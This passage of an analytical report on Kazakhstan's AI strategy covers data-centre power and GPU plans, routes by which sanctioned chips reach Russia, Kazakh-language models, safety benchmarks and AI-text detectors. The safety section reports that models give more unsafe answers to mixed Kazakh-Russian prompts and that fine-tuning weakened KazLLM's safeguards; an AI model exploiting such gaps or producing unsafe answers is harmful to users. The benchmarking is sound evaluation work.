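At the Armenian rate, 125 MW can run about half of the promised 100,000 GPUs, or three-quarters on the optimistic figure. The promise is more plausible if it includes the second 125 MW building that Bektenov announced for 2028, because 250 MW would run about 102,000 GPUs at the Armenian rate. But Firebird spoke of passing 100,000 by the end of 2027. To do that in the 164 MW building, it would have to fill the whole building with the newest chips and reach a density it has so far only planned.

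The US export licence covers 45,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, ServerNews reports. If they use as much power per GPU as the site already running, they would need about 110 MW, which fits a 125 MW building well. The licensed amount is less than half the headline figure, but it would still be at least 25 times what the country has now.

Nobody has explained what will fill the first building. Kazakhtelecom plans to put just over 1,000 GPUs in Data Center Valley next year and about 1,000 more in the Ekibastuz area. Together they would use about 5 MW, and the building has 68 MW, so most of its capacity still needs customers.

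The revenue figures are even harder to follow. In June, the plan was for 100,000 GPUs to earn $3 billion a year. In November, Madiyev gave a figure of "up to" $3.1 billion a year for the entire project, now planned at 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW), and put total investment over 20 years at $115 billion. Twenty years at $3.1 billion is $62 billion, little more than half of the investment, so on the published figures the project would lose money. The revenue figure may leave out what Firebird and other foreign owners earn, or cover only the early phases. It is still more than Madiyev's $2 billion goal for all IT exports in 2029.

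Most of the planned growth also lacks final agreements. Firebird, the investment firm Gaw Capital and the cloud company Boosteroid have signed preliminary agreements for 480 MW, and officials are negotiating with three more companies over another 240 MW. The project needs nearly all of this 720 MW to reach its one-gigawatt target.

### Coal, and a visit from Nvidia's chief executive

Kazakhtelecom's chairman, Bagdat Mussin, accurately describes the project as turning "Ekibastuz coal into digital export revenue". The site has land, cheap power and 300 MW available now, which many competing sites lack. But old coal plants emit about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a gigawatt of data centres running all year could add 8 or 9 million tonnes.

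The national grid has less to spare. Kazakhstan used 124.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and generated 123.1 billion, according to *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water* (Kemelova, 2026). The first three buildings at full load would use about 2.7 billion a year, more than that shortfall. The grid operator, KEGOC, says it has accounted for the data centres and still expects a surplus of 2.8 gigawatts in 2029. The energy ministry plans to add 13 gigawatts by then, compared with peak demand of 17.7 gigawatts last year. The data centres are due to open two years before the expected surplus, and they will compete with households and factories for power if the new plants are late.

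Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Astana on 23 October 2026. According to Birbayeva's *NVIDIA CEO Proposes Kazakhstan as Global Hub for Physical AI* (2026), Huang proposed that Kazakhstan become a global hub for "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines controlled by AI, and Tokayev gave him the Order of Dostyk (Friendship). Euronews' *Nvidia CEO sees Kazakhstan as potential AI hub for Europe* (2026) reports that Huang also said the country could become a major AI hub for Europe. Neither idea came with a contract. Nvidia's blog post that day was more useful because it gave the size of the licence, the third-quarter launch date and Firebird's aim of about 500 MW in Kazakhstan.

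### How restricted goods reach Russia

The US government has a particular reason to be careful about chips sent to Kazakhstan, because they could be moved on to Russia. Western governments have banned the export of most advanced electronics to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Kazakhstan has a land border of about 7,600 kilometres with Russia, and both countries belong to a customs union, the Eurasian Economic Union. Once goods have cleared customs in one member state, they can move to another without clearing customs again.

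In the simplest scheme, a trader sets up a company in Kazakhstan with few staff and no history. The company orders components from Europe or Asia, names itself or a Kazakh factory as the end user, and then sells the components to a buyer in Russia. On paper, the foreign supplier has made a legal sale to Kazakhstan. In a cruder scheme, goods with Kazakh papers set off by road through Russia and never reach Kazakhstan. In May 2023 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of sensitive EU exports bound for Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia seemed to have disappeared on the way. The EU responded the next month by banning the transit of many such goods through Russia.

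The goods that matter most are on the Common High Priority List, which the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up from parts found in Russian weapons and the tools needed to make them. The list has 50 customs codes, and its top tier covers four kinds of integrated circuit. Most of these are ordinary dual-use microchips that work in both household appliances, such as washing machines, and missiles. Kazakhstan's exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022, according to trade data that Bloomberg published in 2023. That is still a small sum, but it understates the chips' military importance because a weapon can depend on an inexpensive chip.

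In 2023 the Kazakh news outlet Vlast, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and Der Spiegel found that Da Group 22, a company founded in Kazakhstan after Russia invaded Ukraine, had bought electronic components from a German supplier and sold them to a company in Russia. They also found links between the people behind the supplier and the buyer. In February 2024 the EU put Da Group 22 on its list of companies that face tighter export restrictions, and it added another Kazakh company that June.

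### What Kazakhstan has done about it

Kazakhstan has not joined the sanctions, but Tokayev and other officials have said repeatedly since 2022 that it will not help anyone evade them. This is a reasonable position for a country that depends on Russian pipelines and railways and also wants Western investment, but it means officials have to stop trade that is usually legal under Kazakh law.

In April 2023 the government began to track goods online as they enter and leave the country. The system lets officials compare what a company imported with what it sent to Russia, but it relies on declarations and can miss goods that traders declare falsely. Kazakhstan also requires export licences for dual-use goods. In October 2023 a deputy trade minister said that the country had banned exports to Russia of 106 kinds of goods related to the war. The ministry soon corrected this, saying that there was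 no ban aimed at Russia, only licensing under the ordinary export-control rules. The effect may be much the same if officials refuse the licences, and the softer wording avoids an open quarrel with Moscow.

A fall in Kazakhstan's recorded exports would be encouraging, but traders may have lied about the goods or moved to another country rather than stopped. There is good reason to suspect that they moved, because by spring 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken was saying that about 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics came from China, which borders Russia and doesn't need a Kazakh middleman. Closing the Kazakh route would therefore improve Kazakhstan's reputation more than it would reduce Russia's supply.

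A better test is to compare three sets of records for the same customs codes: other countries' reported exports to Kazakhstan, Kazakhstan's reported imports from them, and its reported exports to Russia. A gap between the first two suggests that goods disappeared in transit. A jump in the third suggests re-export. If all three fall while shipments to Kyrgyzstan or the United Arab Emirates rise, the trade has probably moved there.

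The Kazakh cases that came to light in 2023 and 2024 involved ordinary chips and drones, not AI GPUs. The best-known diversion of AI GPUs to Russia went through India. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a pharmaceutical company there had re-exported hundreds of servers, some of them containing Nvidia H100s. The case shows that Russian buyers want such machines and can get them through third countries, but it is not evidence that Kazakhstan is one of those countries.

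### The US licence for Ekibastuz

Birbayeva's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Firebird AI Market With Data Center Valley Project* reported in August 2026 that the Ekibastuz project had received export authorization from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls such exports. Korzhumbayev's *NVIDIA Founder Says Kazakhstan Is Emerging as Part of Global AI Infrastructure* reported the same. The figure of 45,000 GPUs came later, in October. None of these accounts gives the licence's conditions.

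Two earlier decisions make the approval less surprising. In November 2025 the bureau licensed Firebird's chips for Armenia, which belongs to the same customs union as Russia and Kazakhstan. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI (press release, *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership*, 2026). Washington seems to prefer having American chips in these countries, under American rules, to leaving the market to China.

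Physical theft should be fairly easy to detect. Nvidia usually builds Grace Blackwell GPUs into racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne, so 45,000 of them would fill 625 racks in one building. An inspector could count the racks in a day. They would also be much harder to hide than the boxes of microchips that small traders can conceal in a lorry.

Remote use is much harder to control. Mussin says that Firebird already has service agreements with major global companies, and most of the computing power is for sale abroad. A Russian company might rent time on the GPUs through a front company in Almaty or Dubai, without having to move any of them. It therefore matters most whether the conditions require Firebird and Kazakhtelecom to establish who really owns each customer, keep records of large training runs, and let US officials inspect those records as well as the racks. China Energy is among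 the companies negotiating for space at Ekibastuz, so the bureau may also want a say in which other companies move in.

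## Building Kazakh-language models and teaching people to use AI

Kazakhstan got its national language model, KazLLM, on 10 December 2024, shortly before the Concept's deadline. Researchers at the Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI), part of Nazarbayev University in Astana, built it. Kazakh is harder for language models than English or Russian, for reasons that also affect every later model.

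### Why Kazakh is hard for a language model

There is little Kazakh text online for a model to learn from. For *SozKZ*, Tukenov (2026) collected 28.4 million documents from 18 public sources. After he removed duplicates, junk and other languages, 13.7 million remained, or about 9 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process). Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 1,600 times as many. Veitsman and Hartmann (2024), in *Recent Advancements and Challenges of Turkic Central Asian Language Processing*, attribute much of the shortage to the continuing influence of Russian in science, education and politics.

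Existing Kazakh text is often poor. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) judged a random sample of 52 Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT and found only 33 sound. Twelve were broken or cut short, and five read like machine translation.

Kazakh also builds long words by adding suffixes. *Кітаптарымызда* means "in our books": *кітап* (book), *-тар* (plural), *-ымыз* (our), *-да* (in). The suffixes change with the sounds before them, so the plural is *-тар* here, *-лар* in *балалар* (children) and *-дер* in *көлдер* (lakes).

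A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually starts from single bytes and joins the pairs that occur together most often in a sample of text. Each Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, so this 14-letter word starts as 28 pieces, while the English phrase starts as 12. What happens next depends on the sample. These two splits are illustrations:

| Sample of text | Possible split | Tokens |
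|---|---|---|
| Mostly Kazakh | кітап · тар · ымыз · да | 4 |
| Mostly English, some Russian | к · і · та · п · та · ры · мы · з · да | 9 |

In the second split, the piece *ры* combines the end of the plural suffix with the start of the suffix meaning "our". The model then has to learn Kazakh grammar from fragments that mean nothing by themselves.

Llama 3.1 needs an average of 4.73 tokens for a Kazakh word and 2.56 for a Russian one (Koto, Joshi and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat*). Companies usually charge by the token and models produce tokens one at a time, so the same answer costs more and takes longer in Kazakh. Newer tokenizers are better, but they still split Kazakh words into more tokens than Russian ones. Google's EmbeddingGemma, a small model for searching text, uses an average of 3.19 tokens per Kazakh word and 1.87 per Russian word (Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and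 colleagues, 2026, *Saidzoda-Kazakh-EmbeddingGemma-300M*).

Laiyk, Orel and colleagues note in *Stereotype Bias in a Bilingual Setting* that people in Kazakhstan often switch between Kazakh and Russian in everyday speech. Developers tend to remove this mixing from their training data. Tukenov, for example, kept only documents that a program identified as Kazakh. The resulting text is tidier, but the model is trained on less of the language that many users will type.

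### How ISSAI made KazLLM

ISSAI took Llama, a model Meta had trained mainly on English, and trained it further on more than 150 billion tokens of Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish. ISSAI says its own staff collected and prepared 95% of this text. They took it from Kazakh websites, news articles and online libraries, and translated good English material into Kazakh. A group called the "Token Factory" cleaned the text. The team also generated artificial questions and answers to teach the model to follow instructions.

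The model comes in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). ISSAI also released compressed copies that can run on workstations and laptops.

The team trained both on eight Nvidia machines in the cloud, which would normally hold 64 GPUs. By Nvidia's ratings, that many GPUs would provide about 63 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, half of what the government had thought a first small Kazakh model would need. ISSAI also didn't have to wait for Alem.Cloud, which started seven months after the release.

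ISSAI says it used no public money, but one of its three sponsors was the government-backed Astana Hub. The others were QazCode, part of the telecoms company Beeline, and a foundation linked to the university.

KazLLM's licence allows research and teaching but forbids commercial use, so a start-up can experiment with the model but needs separate permission to sell anything built on it. In June 2026 ISSAI's deputy director, Amina Baikenova, said that moving from successful research to large-scale use was one of the country's key challenges (ISSAI, 2026). She asked for more computing power and infrastructure. A less restrictive licence would also help, and would cost much less.

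ISSAI tested the model on Kazakh versions of well-known American tests and reports that the 70-billion-parameter version beat other open models in Kazakh and came close to OpenAI's. Koto and colleagues later tested the small version on 13 sets of Kazakh questions. They had an interest in the result because they built a competing model, Sherkala, but they ran every model through the same software.

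| Model (8 billion parameters) | Average of 13 tests | KazMMLU (school subjects) | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| KazLLM | 43.7 | 37.0 | 46.0 |
| Sherkala, before chat training | 45.7 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| Sherkala-Chat | 47.6 | 41.4 | 55.2 |

KazLLM is clearly better than Llama at understanding Kazakh text. But on KazMMLU, the largest test set with questions written for Kazakhstan rather than translated, the small version of KazLLM did slightly worse than the Llama model it was built on. ISSAI's extra training seems to have improved the small model's Kazakh without teaching it much more about Kazakhstan. The large version may well do better.

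ISSAI has since moved beyond text. Its later releases include Oylan, which also handles images and sound, MangiSoz, which translates speech, and Beynele, which makes pictures from written descriptions.

### Three other routes

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the company Inception built Sherkala in Abu Dhabi with the American chip maker Cerebras. They too started from Llama 3.1, but first extended its tokenizer by adding about 31,500 common pieces of Kazakh, Russian and Turkish words to the vocabulary. They gave each new piece a starting value averaged from the five existing pieces closest to it in meaning. The larger vocabulary cut the number of tokens per Kazakh word from 4.73 to 2.04.

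They then trained the model on 45.3 billion tokens, split equally between Kazakh and English. In their trials, using less English hurt the model's English and did little to improve its Kazakh. Chat training then lowered the model's KazMMLU score by ten points.

Tukenov, who works independently, trained his SozKZ models from scratch on Kazakh alone. The largest has about 600 million parameters. At the speed he reports, eight rented GPUs could process his 9 billion tokens in a little over four hours, so almost any university could afford to try this.

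The results are weak, though. The largest model answered 30.3% of questions about Kazakh culture correctly, when guessing would get 25%. Qwen, a slightly smaller general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 31.5%. The questions seem to come from *KazBench-KK*, by Umbet, Murzakhmetov and colleagues, which presents a test with the same number of items, 7,111, on subjects from herding traditions to current politics.

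Tukenov's best result is in sorting texts by topic, where SozKZ beat general models several times its size. He credits the Kazakh tokenizer. But all four SozKZ models scored exactly 25.5%, though the largest is 12 times the size of the smallest, so they may be giving most texts the same topic.

AlemLLM, the state-backed model, is by far the largest, at 247 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computing power than its size suggests. Four of Alem.Cloud's GPUs could hold it. National Information Technologies recommends it for complex analysis and government services but gives no test scores. The company lists AlemLLM, KazLLM and Sherkala together as "national language models", though Sherkala comes from Abu Dhabi.

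Another approach avoids the tokenizer altogether. *KazByte* (2026) proposes feeding Kazakh text into Qwen as bytes through an added component, then retraining only the parts of Qwen that relate one position in a text to another. The rest of Qwen, where the model is thought to store most of its facts, stays unchanged.

### Does Kazakhstan still need its own model?

People in Kazakhstan mostly use foreign chatbots. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini account for about 94% of the country's chatbot traffic, according to figures Ozaman cites for September 2026. Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakh, Azerbaijani Emerge as Fastest-Growing Languages on ChatGPT*, reported in June that use of Kazakh on ChatGPT was rising especially fast, though presumably from a low base.

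General models have also become fairly good at Kazakh. *TUMLU* (Isbarov and colleagues, early 2025) tested models on school questions written in Turkic languages. The largest Qwen model of the time got 75% of the Kazakh maths questions right, but only 52% of the history questions. Kazakh scores for the newest models are hard to find, and the closest substitute is Kyrgyz, a closely related language with even less text online. In *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 68.6% and GPT-5.1 62.6% on a small sample of questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models with stronger ones.

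Saidzoda and colleagues compared search models more directly by testing how often each found the right passage for a Kazakh question among 488 candidates. The best general models succeeded about 92% of the time, and the best specialised Kazakh model they tested succeeded 86% of the time. An older OpenAI search model found only 47%, so buyers can't assume that a well-known company's model will work well in Kazakh. Ozaman found that even the recent Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite occasionally switched alphabets in the middle of a Kazakh word.

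Supporters of a national model rightly point out that a hospital or tax office that sends records to an American company's servers loses some control over them, and that the company could raise its prices or withdraw the service. But an agency can avoid both problems by running any open model, including a foreign one, on a computer in Astana. The argument therefore justifies state computers, and perhaps some fine-tuning, more than it justifies training a national model.

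The cultural argument is harder to settle. ISSAI says that KazLLM helps to preserve the country's heritage "by embedding ideological perspectives, historical contexts, and specialized knowledge", and foreign developers are unlikely to give Kazakh history the same attention. But somebody has to choose those perspectives, and a model meant for government services will probably lean towards official ones. Sherkala scored 51.6 on KazMMLU before its chat training, which shows that adding the right text can teach a model a great deal about the country.

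Building KazLLM also trained ISSAI's local researchers, who did the core work and will keep those skills after the model goes out of date. There is little support outside such institutes. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's AI Challenge Might Not Be Adoption, but Capability* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan ranks 10th in the world for online government services but 115th for cooperation between universities and industry. ISSAI's director, Huseyin Atakan Varol, told the newspaper that nearly all research money comes from the state. The experts it cites want the country to combine global AI with local expertise, and to build its own systems only where depending on others would leave it vulnerable.

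On this evidence, public money is probably best spent on Kazakh-language data and tests. ISSAI has already published over 1,200 hours of transcribed speech and a collection of translated sentences in Kazakh, English, Russian and Turkish. Developers anywhere can use such material to improve their models. The drawback is that foreign companies benefit without paying.

### How safe the models are in Kazakh and Russian

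The main safety study is *Qorǵau* ("to protect") by Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025). They translated a Chinese set of risky questions by hand, replaced the Chinese names and history with local ones, and wrote new questions about sensitive subjects in Kazakhstan and Russia. The final set has 3,786 questions in Kazakh and 4,383 in Russian. Some are direct requests for something harmful, some are disguised requests, and some only sound dangerous, to catch models that refuse too much.

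Twelve models answered, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe. It agreed with human judges about 90% of the time on a sample of 1,000 answers in each language. These are the percentages of safe answers for eight of the models:

| Model | Kazakh | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 96.5 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 87.6 |
| YandexGPT | 90.7 | 93.6 |
| KazLLM, 70 billion | 88.1 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 88.0 | 85.5 |
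| Sherkala-Chat | 87.1 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| KazLLM, 8 billion | 74.8 | 78.0 |

The large KazLLM is about as safe as the Llama model of the same size. The small one is much worse, giving unsafe answers to a quarter of the Kazakh questions, compared with a seventh for Llama. Further training can weaken a model's original safety training, and that probably happened here. The small version is also the easier one for a school or small office to run.

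Most models look safer in Kazakh than in Russian, but Goloburda and colleagues suspect that they often failed to understand the Kazakh question and answered with harmless generalities. Nearly all of them did worst on questions about Kazakhstan's own sensitive subjects. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 11% of these questions in Kazakh, compared with fewer than 2% of other Kazakh questions. Because a refusal always counts as safe, a model can score well on politics and disputed history by declining to discuss them.

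The effect of mixing Kazakh and Russian varied by model. The researchers put 500 direct requests to four models in each language and in a mixture of the two. The large Llama gave 50 unsafe answers in Kazakh, 34 in Russian and 86 in the mixture, while GPT-4o gave 8, 27 and 19. Developers therefore have to test mixed speech separately, because they can't predict its results from those for Kazakh and Russian.

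*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) reports a much less reassuring result for GPT-4o, which refused only 28.2% of 5,717 Kazakh prompts that imitate the way children and teenagers write. The two findings can both be right, because Goloburda and colleagues also count a careful or general answer as safe, while this figure counts only refusals. Schools should still want to know how GPT-4o answered the other prompts, especially as the government brings chatbots into classrooms.

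### AI-Sana and ChatGPT Edu

AI-Sana, the national programme for teaching AI, has three levels, according to National Information Technologies. Schoolchildren get olympiads, an annual "Day of AI" and the TUMO centre at Alem.ai. University students get courses, programming contests and ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for education. Officials, company staff and people changing careers have their own courses, with some of the teaching supplied by the American online-course company Coursera and the Chinese company Huawei.

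The operator does not say how many people have finished or what counts as success. The number of certificates would be weak evidence of learning, because an hour of online video might be enough to earn one. The Concept's education target has a similar weakness, since it counts the universities and colleges that offer AI courses but does not measure what their students can do afterwards.

In late 2025, the education ministry agreed with OpenAI and Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, on 165,000 ChatGPT Edu licences for teachers, sponsored by Freedom. The rollout has since widened. OpenAI sent a delegation to Astana and Almaty in June 2026 and launched what Forbes.kz's *OpenAI запустила в Казахстане масштабный проект* (2026) calls a large-scale project. In November, Tokayev spoke of access for all the country's universities, according to Гринько's *Токаев рассказал о партнерстве Казахстана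 с OpenAI и доступе всех университетов страны* (2026).

The number of licences doesn't show how much people use the program, because a teacher who never opens it counts the same as one who plans every lesson with it. The number of weekly users would be a better measure. Freedom is paying for the licences now, but the ministry will have to find the money if Freedom stops.

Under its standard terms for ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI does not train on users' conversations by default. Schools must still comply with Kazakhstan's personal data law, and a teacher who pastes in an essay with a pupil's name on it is sending personal data abroad. The contract should therefore specify where OpenAI stores the conversations, how long it keeps them and which officials can read them.

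Schools have moved more slowly than Tokayev wanted. His May 2026 decree, described in Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Adopts Decree to Introduce AI into Secondary Education System* (2026), required a full plan by 1 July and pilot schools with working internet connections by 1 August. At the annual teachers' conference in August, Tokayev said that the government had not properly prepared for the new school year and called this "a major shortcoming", according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI in Education*. He also asked for urgent rules on how children and teachers use AI. Such frank criticism is useful because some of the publicity is paid for. Euronews' *How this country is using AI in schools* (2026), for example, is sponsored content.

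To measure whether AI helps pupils learn, the ministry could choose the pilot schools by lottery from all those with good enough internet connections, then compare their pupils' exam results with results at the schools not chosen. If it picks the best-equipped schools instead, their pupils will probably do better whether or not AI helps them.

### Catching AI-written Kazakh

Universities want to know whether students wrote their essays themselves or used ChatGPT. Ozaman's study, from October 2026, gives them strong reason not to trust software to tell the difference. He tested five free detectors trained on English. He ran them on 3,811 Kazakh passages that people had published before ChatGPT existed, including student essays and reports, and 5,597 that AI had written, continued, polished or translated.

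One detector, TMR, labelled human writing as AI-generated 81% of the time. Another, Desklib, flagged 80% of the student essays and reports. A third didn't flag any human writing, but it also missed all the AI text.

Even a lower error rate does great damage when most students are honest. Suppose that AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays. At the rates Ozaman measured across all kinds of text, the detectors would do roughly this:

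| Detector | AI essays flagged (of 50) | Honest essays flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 28 | 773 | 97% |
| Fakespot | 18 | 242 | 93% |
| Ozaman's own | 43 | 9 | 17% |

Turnitin, which many universities abroad use, does not check Kazakh text for AI writing, and GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram do not list Kazakh as a supported language. One company whose software Kazakh universities use advertises false alarms "reduced to 1%", a claim Ozaman did not test.

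His own detector is far better, but the figures probably overstate its accuracy, because he chose its settings after seeing some of the test results. It also catches only 61% of text from KazLLM and Sherkala, so a student who wants to cheat could switch to a Kazakh model. Detectors are particularly unreliable on short answers. One that Ozaman trained on Kazakh wrongly flagged 24% of human passages when he cut them to 50 words. Even with the best of these tools, about one flag in six falls on an honest student, so a teacher should treat a flag as a reason to ask the student about the essay, not as proof of cheating.
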